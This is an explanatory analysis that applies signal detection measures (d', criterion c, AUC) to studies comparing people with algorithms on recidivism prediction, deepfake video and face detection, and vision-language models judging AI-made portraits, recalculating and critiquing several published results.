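| Group | People | LSI-R | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
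| Probationers, 9% sent back to prison or jail | 58% (d' 0.22) | 74% (0.70) | 80% (0.92) |
| Offenders under supervision, 29% rearrested | 57% (0.25) | 62% (0.43) | 66% (0.58) |

Here the algorithms had higher sensitivity than people, which a stricter criterion could not have produced. The researchers fitted the model to other offenders from the same group, which gave it an advantage. The LSI-R did not have that advantage and still did better than people.

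With the short descriptions, people ranked offenders about as well as the statistical model did. When age and earlier offences contain most of the useful information, a person can combine them well enough. Unlike a court file, even the longer descriptions contained only facts relevant to risk. Lin and colleagues expect irrelevant details to make people's predictions worse, but they didn't test this.

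### Which of Dressel and Farid's conclusions survive

Dressel and Farid's main result is sound for the conditions they tested. When untrained people get a few relevant facts and immediate feedback, and the base rate is near one half, a crowd matches COMPAS and one person comes close. The result doesn't extend to rare outcomes or longer descriptions. Scientific American reported that Dressel and Farid contested the new findings, but that neither people nor algorithms came close to perfect prediction in both sides' analyses.

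Their finding that a very simple model can match COMPAS has held up well. Their version with two facts was right 66.8% of the time. Farič and Bratko repeated the test in 2025 and got 66.5% with two facts, 67.2% with six and 66.8% with a small decision tree. They conclude that the data and the difficulty of the problem limit accuracy more than the choice of model does. All of these results come from one county, though, so they can't show that COMPAS adds nothing elsewhere.

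Dressel and Farid contrasted the few facts their participants saw with COMPAS's 137 inputs. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. If so, the contrast overstated how much more information COMPAS uses to score risk, but the accuracy results are unaffected.

The broadest conclusion was that the results "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of algorithmic recidivism prediction". In Lin and colleagues' rankings, both the LSI-R and the statistical model clearly outperformed people, which contradicts that conclusion. Bansak objects for another reason. Courts can use a risk estimate to choose among release, supervision and jail, so it matters whether about 70% of defendants given a 70% risk actually reoffend. He treated the share of the crowd that said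 "yes" as a probability and found that the crowd was overconfident and that two statistical models were better calibrated.

That test put the participants at a disadvantage, because none of them had stated a probability. If 20 people all think that a defendant is slightly more likely than not to be rearrested, all 20 will answer "yes", and the crowd's "probability" will be 100%. The comparison also leaves out COMPAS, so it shows that statistical models can provide useful probabilities on these data, but not that COMPAS does.

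### Rearrest is not the same as reoffending

Hits and false alarms in these studies depend on whether the person was arrested or returned to custody. Someone who commits a crime and isn't caught counts as not having reoffended, so a correct prediction that they would reoffend counts as a false alarm. Breast screening has a similar problem with cancers that only the AI would have found.

The errors may also differ by race. Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* gives the example of a white and a black offender who are released after a year and each commit another crime. The black offender is more likely to be arrested and convicted again.

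Such differences could create the whole gap in base rates. If 60% of both groups committed a new crime, and the police arrested 85% of the black reoffenders and 67% of the white ones, the rearrest rates would be 51% and 40%, as in Broward County. These arrest rates are invented, and the data can't show whether the real ones are similar. But a tool can be perfectly calibrated for rearrest and still overstate the risk that black defendants will commit a crime, relative to white defendants. Neither d' nor c would reveal this, because both are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were the truth.

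### Later comparisons and real judges

Researchers have since reused lay predictions to study how people and programs could work together. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses Dressel and Farid's 20,000 judgements made without information about race. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses predictions that 531 people made about offenders in Pennsylvania for *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021). Both examine a rule in which a person and a program answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. Shared errors limit the rule's accuracy, because nobody checks a wrong answer on which the first two agree. If the crowd and COMPAS had been the first two judges in Broward County, the rule could have been right about at most 81.5% of the defendants.

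Language models have not yet shown an advantage on this kind of problem. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a language model's general knowledge could improve predictions of reoffending among defendants assigned to different judges. The model's predictions explained nothing beyond what the defendants' recorded characteristics already explained. This was a difficult test because none of those characteristics predicted reoffending well either. The study included no human predictions for comparison.

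Evidence about real judges is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes research in which judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants compared with an algorithm. It also describes a 2025 study in which recommendations from the PSA, a pretrial risk tool, produced more errors and more false alarms than judges' own decisions about cash bail. The additional false alarms could simply mean the tool's threshold was too low. When most defendants would not reoffend, a low threshold can also increase total errors, even if the tool ranks defendants better than the judges do. The court could then improve the recommendations by raising the threshold rather than replacing the tool.

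## Deepfake detectors and people judging the same images and videos

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that software has generated or altered to show something that never happened. Three studies from early 2026 tested people and detection programs on the same deepfakes, and their main results seem to conflict. In the first, people did no better than chance on fake faces, while a neural network was right 97% of the time. In the second, people were clearly more accurate than the average of 95 detectors. The third reported a human d' of 7.01, which would make people almost infallible.

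The signal here is a fake, so a false alarm means calling a real face or video fake.

### A competition winner against 15,000 people

The main earlier comparison used 10-second videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that ran from 2019 to 2020. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested the winning program against 15,016 people in two experiments. In the larger one, people saw one video at a time and rated it on a slider from completely confident it was real to completely confident it was fake. Half of the 50 contest videos were fake. The program was trained on other videos from the same collection.

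The deepfake detector did better than most individuals and about as well as a crowd. It was right 80% of the time, compared with 66% for individual paid participants. Averaging the paid participants' answers for each video raised their accuracy to 76%, and unpaid visitors to the website reached 80% as a crowd. The AUC was .957 for the detector and .936 for the paid crowd.

The program's d' depends on how an analyst treats undecided answers. The published percentages imply that it called none of the 25 real videos fake but gave six of them even odds. If even odds count as "fake", its hit rate is .88, its false alarm rate is .24 and its d' is 1.9. If they count as "real", its false alarm rate is 0 and its d' is infinite, or 3.0 with the log-linear correction. The AUC avoids this choice and corresponds to a d' of 2.4.

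In the other experiment, people saw a fake video next to the original and chose which was fake. Among those who judged at least ten pairs, 82% beat the program's accuracy of 65% on the contest's 4,000 test videos. This comparison favours people, because an unbiased observer who is right on 65% of videos shown one at a time would be right on about 71% of pairs. The program was also tested on different videos from the ones people saw.

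### Students, faces and videos

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people and programs on still faces and videos. In the first study, 2,203 students each rated 100 real faces and 100 fakes from 1 ("fake") to 10 ("real"). The fakes came from StyleGAN2, a program that generates faces of people who do not exist, and the researchers removed any with visible flaws.

In the second study, 1,901 students each watched 70 ten-second videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge collection, 35 real and 35 fake. About half the students watched without sound. The researchers tested two detectors on each kind of material. The table shows the better one, with d' and c calculated from the published rates.

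| Observer | Material | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Faces | .31 | .33 | −0.06 | 0.47 |
| Neural network | Faces | .97 | .03 | 3.76 | 0 |
| Students | Videos | .50 | .25 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| FaceForensics | Videos | .83 | .86 | −0.13 | −1.02 |

The students could not tell fake faces from real ones and leaned towards answering "real". The network was excellent at telling them apart and had no bias. On videos, the students were moderately sensitive, while the FaceForensics detector classified 59 of the 70 videos as fake and flagged fake videos no more often than real ones. With only 35 videos of each kind, the 95% interval for the detector's d' runs from about −0.8 to 0.6, but even its upper end is slightly below the students' d'.

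Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also used the full rating scales to calculate an AUC for each student. The averages were .53 for faces and .67 for videos, which correspond to d' values of about 0.1 and 0.6. These values are close to those in the table, so the way the researchers converted ratings into yes-or-no answers does not explain the students' poor results on faces.

The paper's measure of confidence is harder to interpret. The researchers used the rating as the confidence score for real faces and reversed the scale for fakes, so a student who was certain that a fake was real received the lowest confidence score. The averages of 6.77 for real faces and 4.11 for fakes therefore mostly reflect how accurately students judged each type of face. Undoing the reversal gives an average rating of 6.89 for fakes, which means students rated fakes as very slightly more real than real faces.

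Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026) that people did better on videos because videos contain more cues. That is plausible, but the two studies differed in more than movement, since the still faces were entirely artificial, whereas the video fakes were altered recordings of real people. The generator also matters. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes an experiment in which 169 people were right about 58.4% of faces and rated faces from a newer type of generator as less realistic than faces from an older one.

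### The lean towards "real"

Truth bias is the tendency to accept what one sees as genuine. When fakes are the signal, it appears as a positive c. The students had a c of 0.47 for faces and 0.34 for videos. Groh and colleagues' paid participants caught 57% of the fakes and called about 19% of the real videos fake, which gives a c of 0.35, even though they were told in the instructions that half the videos were fake. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) also found that people were more likely to mistake a fake video for a real one than the reverse, and that they overestimated their ability to tell them apart.

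The direction of a bias is easy to misreport. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues counted "real" as the positive answer, which reverses the sign of c. Their published paper correctly says the video detector had a "lie bias" (it leaned towards "fake"), but the abstract of an earlier version of *Is this real?* says the machines had a greater truth bias than people.

People do not always lean towards "real". In one experiment in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, participants correctly identified 85% of real videos and 87% of fakes, which gives a d' of 2.16 and a c of −0.05. The bias can also change during a test. Groh and colleagues' paid participants became 0.9% more likely to answer "fake" with each video they watched, while their overall accuracy showed no clear change. By the end they caught more fakes and called more real videos fake, as one would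 expect if only their criterion had moved.

Outside the laboratory, some truth bias is sensible because fakes are rare, just as a strict criterion is sensible when cancers are rare. If 1% of the videos in a person's feed are fake and the person's d' is 0.67, a criterion (c) of 6.9 gives the most correct answers.

Everyday viewing conditions also make deepfakes harder to detect. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva found that detection fell when fakes were rare, when videos were brief or of low quality, and when viewers had to divide their attention. All the human results in this comparison come from people who knew they were looking for fakes, so they probably overstate how many fakes the same people would notice while browsing.

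### Ninety-five detectors and their training data

Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, tested many more detectors. They trained 32 detector designs on each of three video collections, which gave 95 working detectors because one combination was incompatible. They tested these on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake.

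The first set came from DF40, a standard research collection in which most people face the camera and their faces are easy to see. For the second, 100 people filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers then swapped the faces with free software. A separate group of 100 people judged each set. Each person rated 60 videos on a five-point scale from "definitely a deepfake" to "definitely authentic".

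| | Standard videos: accuracy | Standard videos: AUC | Home videos: accuracy | Home videos: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | .743 | .823 | .784 | .846 |
| Average detector | .610 | .686 | .537 | .583 |

Individual detectors varied widely around these averages. On the standard videos, 16 of the 95 detectors were more accurate than the average person, and 15 of those had trained on other videos from DF40. The best detector was right 93% of the time. Comparing versions of Xception, the design behind the FaceForensics detector that failed in Florida, shows the effect of training data because the versions share the same design.

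| Xception trained on | Standard videos: accuracy | Standard videos: AUC | Home videos: accuracy | Home videos: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | .651 | .818 | .579 | .681 |
| Celeb-DF | .609 | .652 | .596 | .639 |
| DF40 | .876 | .958 | .548 | .585 |

Xception did much better on DF40 videos and slightly worse on home videos when trained on DF40 than when trained on either of the other collections, because it had learned to recognise the type of fake and style of filming found in DF40.

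Training data also helps to explain why detector accuracy differed between the two studies that used Deepfake Detection Challenge videos. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues excluded detectors trained on that collection because they wanted to test existing detectors on unfamiliar material. Their better video detector was right 49% of the time. Groh and colleagues tested a detector that had been trained on the collection, and it was right on 80% of their 50 videos. People's accuracy was similar in the two studies, at 63% and 66%.

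A poorly placed threshold explains some of the other failures. Postiglione and colleagues counted a video as fake if a detector's score was above 0.5, whatever the detector's usual range of scores. After training on DF40, the detector SLADD had an AUC of .979 on the standard videos but was right on only 73% of them. Its published scores imply that it flagged 99% of the fakes and 53% of the real videos. With a neutral threshold, it would have been right on about 92%. Adjusting the threshold could not have improved FaceForensics's accuracy as much unless it ranked the videos much better than its d' of −0.13 suggests.

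On home videos, none of the 95 detectors matched the average person's accuracy or AUC. The detectors' highest accuracy was .631 and their highest AUC was .753. AUC does not depend on a decision threshold, so the human advantage is not due to where the detectors' thresholds were set. No detector had trained on recordings of this kind.

### Where a human d' of 7.01 came from

In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026), 271 people each rated 20 silent five-second clips from a pool of 320, which contained 40 real clips and 40 from each of seven categories of fake. The paper reports an average d' of 7.01 and an average c of 2.86 for people. The highest d' among its ten detectors was 1.18.

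A d' of 7 is a warning sign in a test with 40 clips of each kind. The human false alarm rate was zero, so the calculation needed a substitute. The published values show which one the researchers used. For fakes from a generator called TPSMM, the hit rate was .675, or 27 of 40, and z(.675) is 0.45. The reported d' was 6.82, so

z(F) = 0.45 − 6.82 = −6.37

That is almost exactly z(0.0000000001), which is −6.36. A false alarm rate of 1 in 10 billion reproduces the values of d' and c for all seven kinds of fake.

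Nothing in the data supports such a rate. The result depends almost entirely on the number chosen to replace zero.

| False alarm rate used instead of zero | d' for a hit rate of .675 | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 1 in a million billion | 8.4 | 3.7 |

The log-linear correction uses the number of clips instead of an arbitrary constant. With 27 hits and no false alarms, the corrected rates are 27.5/41 and 0.5/41:

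d' = z(.671) − z(.012) = 0.44 + 2.25 = 2.7

The corresponding c is 0.90. With the correction applied to all seven kinds of fake, d' averages about 2.9 and c averages about 0.8.

Even the corrected value may be too high. When an observer makes no false alarms on 40 clips, their true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%. At that rate, d' for TPSMM would be 1.9. The AUC uses the ratings themselves and needs no correction for a false-alarm rate of zero. The average human AUC was .931, which corresponds to a d' of 2.1.

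The same substitution produced an extreme value at the other end of the scale. A detector called MesoNet labelled every clip fake, so its hit and false-alarm rates were both 1. Replacing each with 1 minus 1 in 10 billion gives a d' of 0 and a c of −6.36, as the paper reports. Hasan and colleagues call that criterion "implausibly extreme" but accept the human d', which depends on the same constant, as evidence of strong discrimination. With the log-linear correction, MesoNet's c is −2.25. Although its d' was 0, MesoNet's scores partly separated real clips from one generator's fakes (AUC .83), so a higher threshold would have made it useful there.

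In one pair of figures, the paper probably lists the human hit rate for AniFaceDiff fakes in the wrong column. It gives 92.5% as the precision, which seems to contradict the zero false alarm rate because it would mean that some "fake" answers were wrong. But all seven comparisons used the same real clips, the other six show no false alarms, and the reported d' fits a hit rate of 92.5%.

### Seventeen raters are not one person

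Hasan and colleagues compared the output of single detectors with scores from groups of people. They converted each person's rating to a number between 0 and 1, then averaged the ratings for each clip. The 271 participants each rated 20 clips, and every clip received about 17 ratings.

Averaging raters' judgments makes a false alarm rate of zero much easier to reach. Suppose each rater wrongly calls 25% of real videos fake, as the Florida students did. If the raters' errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be wrong about a given real clip only 1.2% of the time. Such a group would have a better than even chance of judging 40 real clips without a false alarm.

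Postiglione and colleagues measured how much detection improves when people's ratings of a video are averaged. Each video received about six ratings. On the standard videos, the human AUC rose from .823 for individuals to .948 with a plain average and .952 with an average that gave more accurate people more weight. In terms of d', plain averaging raised sensitivity from 1.31 to 2.30.

Six people with independent errors would have reached 3.2. They fell short because they found some of the same videos misleading. If all raters are equally sensitive, the effect of shared errors is

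d' of the average = d' × √(k/(1 + (k − 1)r))

where k is the number of raters and r is the correlation between two raters' errors. The gain from 1.31 to 2.30 implies an r of about .19. With 17 raters and the same r, averaging roughly doubles d'. A typical individual in Hasan and colleagues' study would then have a d' of about 1.0, which corresponds to an AUC of .76. That is only slightly better than their highest-scoring detector, which had an average AUC of .725.

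The criterion needs the same adjustment. Averaging reduces the noise in the evidence but doesn't move the cut-off on the rating scale, so the cut-off lies more standard deviations from the midpoint. A c of 0.8 for a group of 17 corresponds to about 0.4 for one person. The Florida students had values of 0.34 and 0.47, so these raters were probably no more cautious than other people.

These estimates assume that raters' errors overlapped to the same extent in both studies, although the studies used different videos. They still reflect one person's ability better than a d' of 7.01 does.

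### Combining people with detectors

Postiglione and colleagues also averaged the detectors' scores, then combined the human and detector averages with equal weight. The table shows the two groups separately. Its rates are estimates based on each group's accuracy and F1 score, which combines the hit rate with the share of "fake" answers that are correct.

| Group | Videos | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
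|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Standard | .87 | .09 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Detectors | Standard | .93 | .19 | 2.3 | −0.3 |
| People | Home | .91 | .06 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Detectors | Home | .86 | .64 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

People leaned slightly towards "real", while detectors leaned towards "fake", strongly so on home videos. Postiglione and colleagues reached the same conclusion from the most serious errors, in which a group's average was more than 0.7 from the right answer. In the human group, 14 of the 19 serious errors on standard videos and all eight on home videos were fakes taken for real. The detector group made one serious error on standard videos and seven on home videos, all of them real videos called fake. These numbers are small, so the rates in the table are better evidence of opposite leanings.

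The two groups never made a serious error on the same video. This was almost certain even if their errors were moderately related, because independent errors would overlap on only about 0.02 of the standard videos and 0.07 of the home videos. The researchers nevertheless take the lack of overlap as confirmation that the errors were independent.

The AUCs provide a better test. On the standard videos, the human group had an AUC of .952 and the detector group .949. If their errors were independent, combining the two groups should give about .990, and the actual AUC was .988. So the groups do seem to have had quite different weaknesses on those videos. Hasan and colleagues found another example in fakes from AniFaceDiff, which were the easiest for people, with an AUC of .99, while their ten detectors averaged .49.

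On home videos, adding the detectors did not improve accuracy. The human group alone classified 92.8% of the videos correctly, compared with 92.4% when combined with the detectors, and the AUC was .979 in both cases. The combination did eliminate serious errors, but averaging can do that without correcting any answers. If people give a real video a score of 0.85 and the detectors give it 0.5, the combined score is 0.675, which is still wrong but no longer counts as a serious error.

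People in these combinations never saw the detectors' scores. Groh and colleagues instead showed participants the program's estimate after their first answer and let them change it. Paid participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, still below the program's 80%. Similarly, people working with accurate face matchers did worse than the matcher alone.

The program's errors also misled people. It gave a fake video of Kim Jong-un a 2% chance of being fake, and after participants saw this estimate, the share who correctly identified the video fell from 56% to 34%. For a fake of Vladimir Putin, which the program gave an 8% chance, the share fell from 70% to 55%. Groh and colleagues suggest that people could use their knowledge of the two leaders, while the program had learned from face swaps rather than the altered lip movements in these fakes. Averaging people's separate answers with the program's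 would still have given weight to its mistakes, but it would not have changed what people thought.

### Why the results disagree

The table puts all the comparisons on one scale, d', calculated from AUCs where the studies published them and from hit and false alarm rates otherwise. Group judgments are simple averages of everyone's ratings.

| Material | One person | Group of people | Best detector trained on other collections | Best detector trained on the same collection |
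|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated faces | 0.1 | – | 3.8 | – |
| Challenge videos, 2026 study | 0.6 | – | −0.1 | – |
| Challenge videos, 2021 study | about 1 | 2.2 | – | 2.4 |
| DF40 videos | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Home videos | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | – |
| Silent clips | about 1 | 2.1 | 0.8 | – |

On videos, the human results agree fairly well. Individuals have a d' between about 0.6 and 1.4, and groups have a d' between 2.1 and 2.8. Most of the apparent conflict between a human accuracy of 63% and a d' of 7.01 comes from comparing individuals with groups and from replacing a rate of zero with 1 in 10 billion when calculating d'.

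The detectors vary far more, from no sensitivity to a d' of 3.0, and their training data accounts for much of that range. A detector trained on similar videos can do much better than one person and match or beat a small group. On unfamiliar videos, the best detectors were usually worse than one person, except on DF40. The table also favors detectors because it shows the one that scored best in the test, and someone choosing a detector for unfamiliar videos can't know in advance which one that will be.

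Still faces are the only material on which people were at chance and a detector trained elsewhere was excellent. The researchers chose that detector because earlier work had shown it could find traces left by the kind of generator that made the faces. Its success shows that these traces can be present even when people cannot see them. It does not show that detectors will do equally well on pictures from other generators, or that general-purpose AI models can find the same traces in portraits.

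People had a clear lead over the detectors on the home videos, which are closest to the recordings that a court or a news editor might have to check. But detectors improved greatly on DF40 after training on similar material, and Postiglione and colleagues did not train any on home recordings. Their results therefore can't show whether people would keep their lead over detectors trained on such videos.

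## Nineteen vision-language models and 1,667 adults judging AI-made portraits

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in words, so it can judge whether a portrait is real even though it wasn't built as a deepfake detector. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 such models the portraits that 1,667 adults had already judged. The two best models, both released in July 2026, told real faces from AI-made ones better than the average adult in their 20s. But one of them, Anthropic's claude-fable-5, was right no more often than the average adult in that age group, because it called too many real photographs fake.

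The signal is again a fake, in this case an AI-made portrait. Developers have released newer models since the test, so its ranking applies to models from mid-2026.

### The same portraits for people and models

The human answers come from an online experiment in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). The researchers took 70 photographs from the public collection Flickr-Faces-HQ. Two image generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, each described every photograph and then made a new portrait from that description. This gave 210 images, including the original photographs.

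Each person first judged four practice portraits, two real and two AI-made, and learned the right answers. They then judged 10 real and 10 AI-made portraits without feedback, one at a time and with no time limit.

Kim and colleagues copied this design for the models. Each request gave a model four labelled practice portraits and one new portrait to judge. The model replied "REAL" or "AI", with a confidence from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason, and had no memory of earlier requests. Each model judged 66 real and 132 AI-made portraits, not counting the practice portraits.

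A third of these portraits were real, compared with half of those in a person's session. The researchers therefore gave real photographs half the weight in a model's accuracy and each generator a quarter. This weighting put OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol ahead of claude-fable-5, by 92.8% to 88.6%, even though claude-fable-5 was right on 183 of the 198 portraits and gpt-5.6-sol on 180.

The viewing conditions favoured the models, which received each portrait at its full 512 by 512 pixels, while people saw it at 450 pixels or less and couldn't zoom in. Four-fifths of participants chose the phone version. They were 3.65 percentage points less accurate than those at a computer, although the computer group included few older people.

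### Sensitivity and criterion

People's sensitivity fell steeply with age, while the average criterion stayed near zero in every age group.

| Age | People | Accuracy | Average d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

These people did far better than the Florida students, who could not tell StyleGAN2 faces from real ones. But the fakes came from different generators, and the volunteers here were unpaid and had found the test through social media, so the two results don't show that people have improved.

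Fourteen of the models date from June 2026 or earlier, and the best of them performed only as well as young adults. The next table shows some of the 19 models, with hit and false alarm rates calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the accuracy each model would reach with the same d' and a neutral criterion.

| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Accuracy | Accuracy if c were 0 |
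|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-fable-5 | 1.00 | .23 | 3.41 | −0.97 | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| gpt-5.6-sol | .87 | .02 | 3.13 | 0.44 | 92.8% | 94.1% |
| gpt-5.5 | .79 | .05 | 2.42 | 0.42 | 87.1% | 88.6% |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | .90 | .17 | 2.22 | −0.16 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| claude-opus-4.8 | .96 | .68 | 1.27 | −1.10 | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| llama-4-maverick | .18 | .02 | 1.11 | 1.45 | 58.3% | 71.0% |

The models' criteria ran from −1.10 for claude-opus-4.8, which answered "AI" to 87% of all the portraits, to +1.45 for llama-4-maverick, which judged nearly all of them real. Accuracy alone understates how well models with such extreme criteria can tell AI-made portraits from real ones. The accuracy of claude-opus-4.8 was 22.7 percentage points lower than that of claude-sonnet-4.6, a cheaper model from the same company, but with neutral criteria the gap would have been about 13 points.

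Kim and colleagues conclude that people keep a balance between suspicion and trust that the models lack. But the comparison is uneven because each human value of c is an average over 79 to 764 people, in which opposite leanings cancel out, while each model value belongs to one model. To show that individual people are better balanced than individual models, they would need to report how widely c varied within each age group.

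### What the misplaced criterion cost claude-fable-5

The model called all 132 AI-made portraits "AI" and also 15 of the 66 real photographs. Because the hit rate was 1, the researchers used the log-linear correction:

H = 132.5/133 = .996

F = 15.5/67 = .231

d' = 2.673 − (−0.734) = 3.41

c = −(2.673 − 0.734)/2 = −0.97

Without the correction, their software gave a d' of 5.50. That value is consistent with a substitute hit rate of 0.999999, an arbitrary constant like the one that produced the human d' of 7.01 for deepfake videos. Kim and colleagues recognised the problem and reported the corrected value.

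With a neutral criterion, an observer correctly classifies a proportion Φ(d'/2) of each kind of image. For a d' of 3.41, that is Φ(1.705), or 95.6%. The model would then miss about 6 of the 132 fakes but wrongly flag only about 3 of the 66 photographs instead of 15. It actually scored 88.6%, so its lean towards "AI" lowered its score by 7 percentage points, to the level of adults in their 20s. Gpt-5.6-sol's lean towards "real" lowered its score by only about 1 point.

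The estimate assumes that the evidence for real and AI-made portraits has the same spread. Anyone could test this assumption by drawing ROC curves from the models' confidence ratings, because Kim and colleagues have released every answer with its rating.

### When a lean towards "AI" would be right

A criterion of zero is best only when the two kinds of portrait are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally serious. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* describes bias as the distance from the best criterion for the situation, rather than from zero. Because beta = exp(d' × c), claude-fable-5's criterion corresponds to a beta of exp(−3.31), or about 1/27.

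That would be the best setting if fakes outnumbered real photographs by 27 to 1, or if the two were equally common and missing a fake did 27 times as much harm as a false alarm. Few places on the internet have such a high proportion of fakes. If only 1 portrait in 100 is AI-made, a missed fake would have to be about 2,700 times as harmful as a false alarm for this setting to be best.

Suppose a dating site checks 10,000 profile pictures, of which 100 are AI-made. At the rates in the test, claude-fable-5 would flag nearly all 100 fakes and about 2,250 real photographs. gpt-5.6-sol would flag about 87 fakes and about 150 real photographs, although the second figure is rough because it rests on a single false alarm. gpt-5.6-sol's criterion would give the most correct answers if real photographs outnumbered fakes by 4 to 1.

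A strong lean towards "AI" could make sense in a first check if someone with a stricter criterion then looks at every flagged picture. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists have similarly been told to read all the images with a lenient criterion and then reread the positive ones with a strict one. The dating site would still have to pay for more than 2,000 second looks, so it might prefer to change the model's criterion, if it can do so without making the model less sensitive.

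### The highest d' a person could score

A person judged only 10 portraits of each kind. Someone who got all 20 right would have a corrected hit rate of 10.5/11 and a corrected false alarm rate of 0.5/11, which gives

d' = 1.69 − (−1.69) = 3.38

So even a participant who made no errors could not have reached claude-fable-5's score of 3.41. A model that made no errors on its 132 and 66 portraits would have scored 5.1.

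The correction also lowers scores that are below the maximum. In Hautus's 1995 simulations, it lowered them most when there were few trials or the criterion was far from neutral. A person with a true d' of 2.41 and a neutral criterion would score about 2.26 on average in sessions of this length.

This is one reason Kim and colleagues give two figures for adults in their 20s. Calculating d' for each person and then averaging gives 2.33. Pooling everyone's answers first gives 2.41, and the correction has almost no effect on this figure because there are 7,640 answers for each kind of portrait. Hautus (1997), in *Calculating Estimates of Sensitivity from Group Data*, compared the two methods by simulation and found pooling less biased when each person has few trials, and averaging less biased when each has many.

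The models' published values are calculated from all their answers together, so the pooled 2.41 is the fairer comparison. Scoring the models in short sessions as well would also be fair. The estimates below do this by averaging the corrected d' over sessions of 10 real and 10 AI-made portraits drawn from each model's answers.

| Observer | Average d' over short sessions | d' from all answers together |
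|---|---|---|
| Adults in their 20s | 2.33 | 2.41 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | about 2.7 | 3.13 |
| claude-fable-5 | about 2.4 | 3.41 |

In short sessions, claude-fable-5's lead nearly disappears. Comparing a model's 3.41 with the human average of 2.33, as Kim and colleagues do in their discussion, therefore exaggerates the difference. The model may still be better than a young adult, because 10 hits out of 10 look the same whether the true hit rate is 95% or 99.9%. Short sessions also make bias look smaller. A person who answered exactly like claude-fable-5 would have an average c of about −0.5 instead of −0.97.

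Pooling also has a fault. It lowers d' when people differ in skill or criterion, and Stanislaw and Todorov advise against it in that case. The young adults did differ, since their accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, compared with the 7 or so that chance alone would produce in a test of 20 portraits. Allowing for both faults, the average young adult's true d' was probably about 2.5 or 2.6.

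That is still below both leaders. For gpt-5.6-sol, the 95% interval runs from 2.65 to 3.75, so its advantage over the average young adult is likely but could be small. The interval for claude-fable-5 runs from 3.10 to 3.75, but its lower end is too high. The researchers obtained it by repeatedly drawing a random set of faces from the test and recalculating d'. Since the model caught every fake, every set has a perfect hit rate, and the interval reflects only uncertainty about false alarms. Catching all 132 fakes is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 97.8%, which would give a d' of about 2.75.

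One photograph can change d' a lot at these levels. When the researchers reran gpt-5.6-sol at maximum reasoning effort, it got three more portraits right overall and made no false alarms. Its corrected d' rose from 3.13 to 3.63, mostly because it correctly judged the one real photograph it had previously called fake.

A model can be more accurate than the average young adult and still be less accurate than many young adults. After removing the variation due to chance, the standard deviation of young adults' accuracies is about 7 percentage points. If their true accuracies follow a beta distribution (a smooth curve confined between 0 and 100%), about three in ten people in their 20s would be more accurate on these portraits than gpt-5.6-sol. Each person gave only 20 answers, which is too few to identify who those people are. The usual formula for a confidence interval around d' needs at least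 50 to 100 trials of each kind, according to Jeff Miller (1996).

### How much the answers changed with the examples

Kim and colleagues repeated the test five times with different practice portraits. The two leading models stayed ahead, with average accuracies of 92.1% for gpt-5.6-sol and 91.9% for claude-fable-5, though gpt-5.6-sol fell to 84.5% with one set. Claude-fable-5 had done worst with the original set, so its bias towards answering "AI" probably lowered its accuracy by less than 7 points with most of the other sets.

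Across the 19 models, the answer changed at least once in the six runs for 25.7% of portraits. That figure grows with the number of runs, because each run is another chance for an answer to change. It also includes changes unrelated to the examples. When the researchers sent identical requests to four of the models 15 days later, some answers changed, even though the models were set to give the most repeatable output possible.

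| Model | Answers that changed with the same examples | Answers that changed with different examples |
|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| qwen3-vl-235b | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| gpt-5.5 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| gpt-5.4 | 11.6% | 14.4% |

Most of the change in the first two models came from the examples, while most of the change in the two OpenAI models would have happened without them. The researchers did not repeat identical requests with any of the July models, so it is unknown how much of gpt-5.6-sol's instability came from the examples.

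The published accuracies also do not show whether new examples changed a model's sensitivity or only its criterion. For example, gpt-5.6-sol's accuracy would fall from 92.8% to 84.5% if its criterion (c) moved from 0.44 to about 1.06 while its sensitivity (d') stayed at 3.13.

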